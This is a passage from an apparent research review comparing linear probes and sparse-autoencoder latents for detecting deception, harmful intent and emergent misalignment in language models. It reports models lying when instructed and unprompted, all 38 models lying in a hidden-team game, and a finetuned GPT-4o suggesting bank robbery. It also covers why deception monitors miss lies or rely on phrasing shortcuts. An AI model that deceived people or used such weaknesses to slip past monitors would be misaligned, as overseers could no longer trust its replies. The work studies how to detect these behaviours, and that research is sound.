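| Lying about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The narrow probe separates the replies better than the general probe, but most of the rise in AUC from 0.374 to 0.697 comes from scoring them in the right direction. The general probe's AUC is below 0.5, which means it tended to score honest replies above deceptive ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.626, which accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.32 gain. The direction still matters because a developer without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

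One example suggests why the general probe pointed the wrong way. The model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but the "overt lie" probe did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the general probe may flag true statements when the model's role calls for a lie. The general probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

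### How far the narrow labels explain the gain

The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score. The smallest test set has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. If 16 unrelated probes scored those replies at random, the best would have an AUC of about 0.64 on average, or about 0.57 on a set of 200 replies. The actual probes resemble one another, so chance would raise the best score by less, but it probably still accounts for some of the gain.

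Luck can't explain all of the gain. Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in half, picked the best probe on one half and checked it on the other. The same probe was also best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% for a probe chosen at random from the 16.

Choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples from the test set, and training a probe directly on those examples can work better. Such probes had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies almost perfectly within most sets. This doesn't show that the model has a feature for each kind of deception, since a probe can fit a category for which the model has no feature.

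Narrow probes would be most useful to a developer who knows which kind of deception to expect but has no examples of it. Natarajan and colleagues tested this case by having a model write examples of each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected from random ranking, and it beat the general probe in 12. The matching probes were nearly perfect on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, but so were many of the other probes. The researchers conclude that the probes partly detect a general intent to deceive. The test was fairly easy because the examples, like the probes' training data, came from instructions to deceive.

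The researchers' other main argument for narrow probes is that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC (71.0% in a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B). But pairs can differ in their wording as well as in the kind of deception they describe, and the figure doesn't separate these two effects. It also depends on how widely the researchers varied the other factors. They tried only three layers of Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the model, and including very early layers would probably have raised the share of variation explained by layer.

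The 16 probes also duplicated one another. The researchers sorted them by how similarly they scored the same replies, and the 16 kinds of deception fell into four groups.

| Group | Kinds of deception | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty | 0.53 |
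| 3 | Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit | – |

These groups don't follow the meanings of the labels. The deceptive instruction for "counterfeit" was to make up sources or evidence, and the one for "forgery" was to fabricate details or evidence. These are almost the same behaviour, yet "forgery" was grouped with white lies and "counterfeit" was on its own. The honest instructions in the two pairs differ more, so their wording may have separated the labels. Sixteen kinds is too fine a division for these probes, but the model may not distinguish exactly four kinds either.

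### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

A researcher can also divide deception by the form a lie takes. Moustafa and colleagues added examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data of a logistic probe, one at a time or all three together. They tested the probe on four sets from Liars' Bench, using an earlier and a later layer.

| Test set | Best added examples, earlier layer | Best added examples, later layer |
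|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | None | None |
| Choosing a wrong answer to prevent harm | Fabrication | Omission |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | Omission | Omission |

The mixture of all three types was never the best choice, which is evidence against pooling every kind of lie. But it is hard to predict from the names which single type will work best. Omission worked best for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge, even though such a denial is an outright false statement. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so some of them may be due to chance.

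They also tested whether an SAE makes deception easier to find. They trained the same seven kinds of detector on Gemma 2 27B's activations and on an SAE's 131,072 latents. The average AUCs for activations and latents, respectively, were 0.66 and 0.67 on the first test set in the table, 0.53 and 0.51 on the second, 0.51 and 0.51 on the third, and 0.46 and 0.42 on the last. Most of these scores are close to chance, so we can't learn much from comparing them.

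The more informative detectors used labels from the test sets and activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. On the set about hazardous knowledge, they scored 0.79 with activations and 0.76 with SAE latents. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information, and the larger problem was that training on one set of lies did not transfer to another.

That set also produced scores far below 0.5. In a Mistral model, most detectors trained on other lies scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. The wording of the replies may explain the scores more simply. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B in this set were denials of knowledge, and that checking for such a denial gave an AUC of 0.916 without using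 any activations. A probe that associated "I don't know" with honesty would rate most of these lies as less deceptive than the honest replies. The low score in Llama also depended on the layer. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 at layer 20, but a probe trained the same way at the middle layer separated the lies from the honest replies well.

### The case for a general direction

Probes can fail to transfer from one kind of falsehood to another even if the model has a general direction for truth or deception. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe trained on one kind may find a direction that works only for that kind and miss the general one.

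One study trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these five domains and to most tests of honesty, but scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. However, a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. After removing the directions that worked in every domain, the study found others that worked in only one, and further experiments revealed some that worked in several. On this account, deception can be both one concept and many, because a model can have directions at every level of generality.

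The joint probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pooling arithmetic for refusal applies here too. Suppose eight kinds of lie have eight perpendicular directions. A probe along their sum would register each kind at 1/√8, or about 0.35, of its strength. If honest replies vary little along that line, the probe would detect all eight, but it would register zero for a ninth kind perpendicular to the rest. A joint probe therefore has to be tested on a kind of lie absent from its training data.

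Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each time holding out one dataset for testing. The average score on the held-out datasets was about 0.92, excluding the one about hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that quite different lies share something a probe can detect, at least in a large model.

A direction made without any labelled lies did equally well in that comparison. The method comes from *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). They had two small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The resulting direction separated lies from honest replies to some degree in five test sets. Deception showed no clear clusters in their experiments, although sycophancy split into two.

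Al Zami and colleagues added roles that falsely deny knowing something, along with honest counterparts. At the middle layer, the new direction beat probes trained on a single dataset in three of four models and failed in the fourth, a Qwen model. To find out what the direction was detecting, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama, all with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." The persona directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

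A different direction worked better on lies about knowledge. The researchers found it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This *knowledge direction* separated false denials from identically worded honest ones clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. A general direction can therefore detect many lies and still miss a kind that depends on what the model knows. Even the best detector in the study caught fewer than half of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers.

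Most of these general directions come from lies the model was instructed to tell, but a developer would worry more about lies it tells unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but did not tell it to. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

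Luikham also tested whether coarse and fine labels transfer equally well. Balanced accuracy in the first row of this table is the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest replies.

| What the probe had to identify | Trained on spontaneous lies, tested on instructed ones | Trained on instructed lies, tested on spontaneous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or honest (balanced accuracy) | 98% | 89% |
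| Fabrication | 100% | 16% |
| Omission | 92% | 39% |
| Honest replies | 94% | 99.5% |

A probe trained on instructed lies could recognise spontaneous deception in general but not its type. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the 89% came from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt, while the probes for types used the tokens of the reply. The type probe also recognised nearly all honest replies, so it may have labelled most spontaneous lies "honest" rather than confused one type with another. The fine labels transferred well in the other direction.

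*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies perfectly detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The models had fewer than 4 billion parameters and lied only when told to, so the result is better evidence that models represent deception similarly across languages than that they represent different kinds of deception similarly.

### Deception latents that did not stop the lies

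If a single SAE latent represented deception, turning it down should make a model lie less. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game in which each model secretly led one of two teams. The other players demanded to know which side it was on, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some played as few as two games.

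The researchers looked for SAE latents whose labels, written by a language model, related to deception. In a Gemma model, latents labelled for betrayal, manipulation and falsehood were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 latents with relevant labels, but the model kept lying about its team even when they turned the latents down or up as far as the tool allowed. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could control at least some topics.

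The labels may have been wrong, since the texts that most strongly activate a latent may describe betrayal in a novel and have little to do with telling a lie. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that steering with latents labelled for disclaimers about being an AI instead produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

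A better way to find relevant latents may be to compare their activity on lies and honest replies. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* and found several latents that changed consistently when they told the models to answer falsely. These latents might respond to the instruction instead of the lie, so they may not detect lies in a game where nobody tells the model to lie.

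The dictionary may also have been too fine-grained. If it divides lying among many latents, as in the worked example of absorption, the others may still produce the lie when a researcher turns one down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw something similar with three latents unrelated to deception. Suppressing any one left the model's answers to other tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced those answers to placeholder text.

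Deception may have no single mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare it with a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without representing the concept, because each one arises from the search. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflex-like deception to have separate mechanisms in different situations. The game in which players hide their team also raises the problem of role-play, because hiding it is part of playing well.

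DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast the game with a second experiment, in which unlabelled latents separated replies that carried out an insider trade from replies that refused. This doesn't show that the SAE contained a signal for deception, because carrying out a forbidden trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the latents that differed most concerned quantities, market regulation and trading.

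Luikham's steering results suggest that single directions can control some lies. Subtracting a fabrication direction derived from instructed lies turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers. A direction derived from spontaneous lies did so in 86% of cases, and random directions in 35%. These percentages are imprecise because few scenarios had produced fabrications, and the model was an earlier Llama in a different setting. Still, the results make it more likely that a single direction could have controlled the lies in the game.

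A follow-up could help separate these explanations by choosing latents whose activations differ between lies and honest replies in the game itself, then turning them down one at a time and all together. If turning down a single latent stopped the lying, the original labels were probably the problem. If only turning down the whole group stopped it, the dictionary had probably divided the behaviour too finely. If neither worked, it would be more plausible that this kind of lying has no single mechanism, although the SAE might also have failed to capture it.

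## Concepts that a probe finds and single latents miss, and the reverse

To compare probes with dictionaries fairly, researchers have to test both on the same concept, model and examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a test for harmful intent.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether the user was asking for something harmful. The label depended only on the request, so a harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

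The harmful requests in the training set came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added one of four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless without changing their text, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 of the same kinds for validation.

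Another 3,850 examples tested the detectors on unfamiliar data. They came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They also used two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making a request harmless.

The researchers compared a *dense* probe, which uses every entry of the activation, with sparse probes, which use only one or a few SAE latents. The dense probe did better on unfamiliar data. The researchers had expected the sparse probes to do better, because a few well-chosen latents should capture the concept itself, while a dense probe can also pick up accidental differences between the training sets.

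| Detector | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse than the dense probe, though sometimes close after the SAE had extra training on chats |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the dense probe on the activations | 0.048 below it |

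A loss of 0.048 means that the probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about one pair out of 20 instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction uses every latent that fires, so choosing too few latents can't explain this loss. The SAE apparently discarded information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

Finetuning the SAEs on chats closed about half the gap between the sparse probes and the dense one, which fits the earlier finding that chat data gives a cleaner refusal latent. But finetuning reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, so it may have concentrated the concept in fewer latents without restoring much of the missing information.

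Adding the probes' own prompts to the SAE's finetuning text made no significant difference. If the SAE had lacked a good latent only because such prompts were rare, adding them should have helped. The researchers warn, however, that their measurements may have been too noisy to show small improvements.

### Four explanations for the gap

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest four explanations and suspect that several of them apply.

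The most serious possibility for SAEs is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. Perhaps the concept is fuzzy and depends on the values of whoever labels the examples. The researchers point out that the dense probe's success on unfamiliar data would then be surprising.

The SAE may also lack some of the relevant features, so a sparse probe has to approximate them with other latents. The loss from reconstruction supports this explanation. Or the SAE may have the features but represent them badly, for example because of absorption.

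The dictionary may represent misleading cues as cleanly as real ones. A sparse probe would then be no more likely to select the real ones, which would explain why about 20 latents did well on familiar data and worse on other data.

The researchers had already used the SAE to find one misleading cue. In an early version of the test, a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the dense probe's success, although the researchers think they could have found the cues in other ways.

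### Other tests of sparse and dense probes

A result for one concept in one model could be an exception. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 113 tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

With so many SAEs available, one of them will beat an ordinary probe on some test set by luck. The researchers therefore asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would lead to better detectors. For each of 113 tasks, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data. They did this first with five standard methods, then with SAE probes added. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance.

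SAE probes brought no improvement on average when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. An improvement seemed plausible because these probes start from units that already resemble concepts. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

Dictionary size made little difference to probe quality, but probes were better when the SAE had a higher L0 or when they used more latents. A researcher who can't detect a concept with a few latents may therefore gain more from a less sparse dictionary than from a larger one.

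A latent can seem to represent a concept when it represents something narrower. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, and its automatically generated label was "mentions of living rooms". On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent represented the English phrase more than the concept, which testing on English examples alone could not have revealed.

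Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE detectors of harmful biology requests when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested this method on 60 tasks. SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But their share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, through a learned weighting of its tokens.

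More recent results support the same conclusion. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared the best single SAE latent for a label with the best single coordinate that needed no SAE training. The coordinate had a higher AUC in all 18 settings, but by as little as 0.0002, and the settings covered only nine model-task pairs.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) reported a case in which one dictionary captured one concept well and a related one badly. The agents in the study received a short instruction, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items, and could either act or ask a question. Each instruction appeared twice, once with a list that made it clear and once with a list that made it ambiguous. The agents often asked a question even when the instruction was clear.

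In Gemma 2 2B, ten latents from an SAE with about 16,000 matched a dense probe at predicting whether the model would ask for clarification. But 50 latents predicted whether the request was ambiguous with an AUC of only 0.80, compared with 0.99 for a dense probe. A researcher who looked at only a handful of latents might conclude that the model hardly represents ambiguity.

Ambiguity here depends on how the instruction relates to the list, which may be why no small group of latents captured it. The SAE was also trained on the base model and reconstructed the chat model's final token poorly, which may have contributed to the result. The researchers examined only one layer.

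### How a probe can create a concept

A dense probe can score well on a concept the model doesn't represent, because a probe with enough adjustable weights can separate examples for almost any labelling. Its score, used so far as evidence that the model represents a concept, is therefore not conclusive.

Suppose a researcher labels each of the 200 laptop replies by tossing a coin. Each reply's activation h has 3,584 entries, as in Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe needs a direction w and an offset b such that w·h + b is positive for heads and negative for tails. Setting this score to exactly 1 for heads and −1 for tails gives 200 equations with 3,585 unknowns (3,584 weights and the offset). These have a solution if the activations are in *general position*, which here means that none is a weighted average of the others, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. Activations of different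 texts usually meet this condition. The probe therefore has an AUC of 1 on its training data, and "heads" appears to be a concept in the model.

There are 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, ways to divide 200 replies into two labelled groups, and a linear probe can reproduce every one. Thomas Cover proved the general result in 1965. For n points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

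2 Σₖ₌₀ᵈ C(n − 1, k)

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. If n is at most d + 1, the sum covers every k from 0 to n − 1 and equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the total is 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives an approximation for larger n. For d = 3,584, it produces the following results.

| Labelled examples | Share of labellings that a linear probe can separate |
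|---|---|
| Up to 3,585 | All |
| 4,046 | All but a negligible share |
| 7,170 | Half |
| 8,000 | Practically none |

The second row gives the size of the training set in the harmful-intent test. A dense probe could have fitted almost any random labelling of those 4,046 examples, so its training AUC of 1.0 is no evidence that Gemma represents harmful intent, but its results on held-out examples are.

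A single latent has much less freedom because it assigns one number to each reply, and the researcher can choose only a threshold and which side of it counts as "heads". That allows at most 400 labellings of 200 replies. Searching all 16,384 latents raises the limit to 6.6 million of the 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible labellings, so even the best latent would almost certainly fail to fit the coin tosses. A single latent that fits 200 labels perfectly is therefore strong evidence that it tracks something related to them. A perfect fit by a dense probe is weaker evidence, because the probe might have fitted any labels.

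### Control tasks and new kinds of data

Testing a probe on new examples catches the simplest form of this problem. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would score about 0.5 on replies it had not seen. But a probe could still do well on new examples by memorising something that also appears in the training examples, such as particular words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Their probes identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising which word has which label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on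 the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network were almost equally good at the real task, but the neural network learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, although the linear probe also memorised many arbitrary labels, though fewer than the neural network did.

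*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the control task. The task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb, so it looks little like natural language and mainly rewards memorisation.

A good control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes used a model's activations to predict whether it would succeed on a question. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes had a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5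 7B.

A probe for harmful intent can easily rely on the wording of requests instead of recognising harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training, but detected only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the training collections, so the probes could have reached their high accuracy there without recognising harm.

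The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 79% of the rewritten requests from one collection. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, it flagged 4%. The probe had learned the phrasing of the harmful requests in its training data. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

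AdvBench, one of the two unfamiliar collections, was also in the unfamiliar data for DeepMind's test, where the dense probe was nearly perfect. The training data may explain the difference. DeepMind's researchers had removed differences in formatting and included harmful text in harmless requests, so alarming words were a less reliable cue. Wang and colleagues also used a different measure, recall at a fixed threshold, which can be low even when the AUC is high.

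A probe's success therefore only supports the claim that a model represents a concept if the shortcuts available in training fail on the test data. New examples from the same datasets are not enough, because the question marks in Alpaca would have helped on those too. New datasets are better, but they can share a shortcut with the old ones. The most convincing tests change the concept and keep everything else the same, or the reverse, as the bread example does.

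The model may not use the information a probe reads. In the study of agents, moving Gemma's activations along the direction for asking made it act in 83% of the cases where it would otherwise have asked a needless question. Moving them towards "the request is clear" along the ambiguity direction changed none of 76 such cases. The activations contained information about whether the request was clear, but the model's decision did not seem to depend on it, at least along that direction.

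### Concepts that nobody had labelled

Probes and taxonomies can find only what someone has labelled, whereas an SAE can contain latents for concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have done badly in some studies and well in others because the studies had different aims. In the unsuccessful studies, researchers already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or steer with it. In the successful ones, they were trying to find out which concept mattered, for example in making people click on a headline. "Surprise" is a familiar idea, but a researcher may not know in advance that it is the answer.

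They attribute the poor detection results to the reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. A method with less information can still do better when data is scarce or noisy, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested those conditions and found no advantage, which makes the explanation more convincing.

A latent that misses some examples of its concept is less of a problem when researchers use it to look for hypotheses than when they use it as a monitor. If a latent leads them to the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can label headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without using the latent again.

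Narrow latents can also be an advantage. In one study that Peng, Movva and colleagues describe, a model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began that line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A broader latent for animals would not have shown this.

Probes can help with discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation could help tell AI-written text from human text, because the AI-written examples more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same flaw in the dataset by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. But the probe still needed examples labelled "AI" and "human", and it has only one direction, which may hide the second or third most important cue.

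A latent can reveal errors in a dataset's labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with labels that turned out to be wrong. A panel of three language models judged 25% of the labels incorrect. On those sentences, the latent did better than a probe trained on the faulty labels, but testing only on mislabelled sentences favours any detector that did not learn from the wrong labels. On the whole test set, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate.

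The best-known discovery of this kind in safety research came from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow finetuning makes a model misbehave much more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field. A version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The training examples had obvious labels, such as "insecure code" and "wrong car advice", but these did not explain why the model would suggest a robbery.

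The researchers gave the model 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, before and after finetuning. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen, and steered with the top 1,000. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, named the "toxic persona" latent, fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the finetuned models.

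The other nine latents included several for sarcasm, and their effects differed. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire latent produced factual errors. A single label such as "misaligned" would have hidden this difference.

The toxic persona latent also responded to smaller proportions of bad finetuning data than the usual tests did. Its activation rose clearly when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared on that test at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

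The researchers began the search knowing that the models misbehaved, and they had prompts that showed it. When they ranked latents using only the finetuning data, the toxic persona latent was still in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed it. But they needed the known misbehaviour to test which latents caused it. No one can read 2.1 million descriptions, so every search needs some way to shorten the list, and a latent that is ranked too low will go unnoticed.

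Later work found latents that the first ranking could miss. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at latents whose activation had fallen during finetuning and found several that could make the models behave well again.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, pointed out that the latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They instead estimated how much each latent contributed to a particular reply:

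δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient, which gives how the loss on that reply changes when the activation changes slightly. The first factor, −(g·d), is large if moving along d would make the reply more likely. The second is large if the activation lies further along d than usual. A latent therefore scores high only if it can promote the reply and is unusually active. The researchers compared these scores for good and bad replies to the same prompt.

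They applied the method to a model with emergent misalignment and to one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same latent ranked first in both cases and was the most effective for steering towards either behaviour, although a taxonomy would probably list these as separate problems. The latent activated on heated political argument, and increasing its activation made the model write in an aggressive, extreme style, so they called it the "provocative" latent.

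*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found persona latents in four open-weight models, and steering with single latents could increase or reduce misalignment. According to the study, comparing a model before and after finetuning through one fixed dictionary can show whether an existing latent has become stronger or weaker, but not whether the model has formed a new feature. *Crosscoders*, which learn one dictionary from the activations of both models, may be able to find such features.

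## Whether a safety-relevant feature can exist at one granularity and not at another

A "deception" latent can have a recall of 1 in a small dictionary and 0.1 in a larger one. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a deception feature at one granularity and lacks it at another. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A feature is a unit of a decomposition.
2. The units of a decomposition change with its settings.
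3. So a feature exists only relative to a granularity.

The evidence for premise 2 is strong. Latents split, merge and stop firing as dictionary size and sparsity change, and even changing the random initialization produces different latents. Premise 1 is much weaker, because the units of the tool may not be properties of the model.

### Units of the tool and properties of the model

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished model, so replacing a dictionary of 16,000 latents with one of a million doesn't change the model's weights or replies. Any difference in which concepts appear is due to the dictionaries, and a concept missing from one of them can still be present in the model.

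Something can exist independently of the tool needed to observe it, as bacteria do of the microscope. This weakens one answer a defender of premise 1 could give, that nobody has observed a feature without some tool. Some of the evidence also doesn't require a dictionary. Researchers can find a refusal direction by subtracting one average activation from another, and removing that direction changes what the model writes.

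A better defence is that some quantities depend on scale. The measured length of a coastline grows as the ruler gets shorter, and no ruler gives the true length. If deception is like coastline length in this respect, the question of whether a model has it may have no answer until someone specifies a level of detail. Distinguishing the tool from the model does not refute this version of the argument.

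The answer also depends on what "visible" means. If a concept is visible when it has a unit of its own, deception can clearly be visible at one granularity and not at another. This follows from premise 2, and we learn little about the model from it.

If a feature exists whenever it can be read from a combination of units, the dictionary's settings matter only if the dictionary discards information, as happened in the harmful-intent test. Whether a feature can be read also depends on the kinds of probe we allow. A linear probe can miss a concept stored along a curve, while an unrestricted function could read almost anything about the input, because different texts almost always produce different activations.

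If a feature exists when it affects behaviour, its existence doesn't depend on granularity, because adding a given direction to the model has the same effect whichever dictionary it came from. But the dictionary influences which directions a researcher tries and how much of the effect each latent has by itself. If a hundred latents jointly produce a lie, each may have too small an effect to notice.

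A concept can therefore gain or lose a unit in the decomposition while the information and effects in the model stay the same. It is unclear whether that information and those effects amount to one feature. Researchers and philosophers have taken three positions that bear on this question.

### Fixed features, instruments and real patterns

One position is that the model has a fixed set of features, which tools recover more or less well. Besides their theorems, Peng and colleagues offer an informal argument for it. Someone with a small vocabulary who describes the view from their window every day, and usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk, could save space by using one word for both, "sidewalktree". But a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and another that cancels the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" avoid this, so people with different windows should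 end up with many of the same words. Peng and colleagues point to Swadesh lists, which contain concepts such as "river" and "five" that practically every language has a word for.

On this view, a model either has a deception feature or does not. Deception might be one of the model's basic parts, or it might be a combination of parts, such as a belief, a conflicting statement and an aim, in which case a perfect dictionary would have no deception latent. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle suggests that larger dictionaries with the right sparsity should help settle which it is, at least for common features. The main weakness of this view is that nobody has shown that a chatbot's activations are sums of a few fixed parts.

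One can also treat latents, probes and clusters as instruments and judge them by how useful they are. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind are unsure whether "true concepts" exist in models. They argue that detecting deceptive alignment may not require finding such concepts, because a decent approximation of the model's computation could be enough. They therefore judged SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent. Someone choosing a detector would pick the probe, regardless of why it succeeded.

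On this view, how many features to use for deception is a practical choice. One label may be best for a shop that wants to catch false claims about laptops, and 16 may be best for a research team. But a developer also needs a reason to expect a detector to keep working. Two probes with the same score could perform very differently on a new kind of lie if one detects something the model uses to deceive and the other detects the phrasing of the test set. To explain that difference, the developer would have to examine what is in the model.

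In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between these two. He held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. His main example is a picture of 900 dots in which black and white squares alternate, with some noise. If the noise flips 1% of the dots, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits instead of 900. The exceptions take about 422 bits at 10% noise and about 730 at 25%, so the pattern is still real at both levels. At 50% they take all 900 bits, and no pattern is left.

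A coarse pattern can be real even if no single fine part corresponds to it. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. A "glider" is a pattern of five "on" cells that seems to travel across the grid. No cell moves, but anyone who tracks gliders can predict much of what happens without calculating every cell's state.

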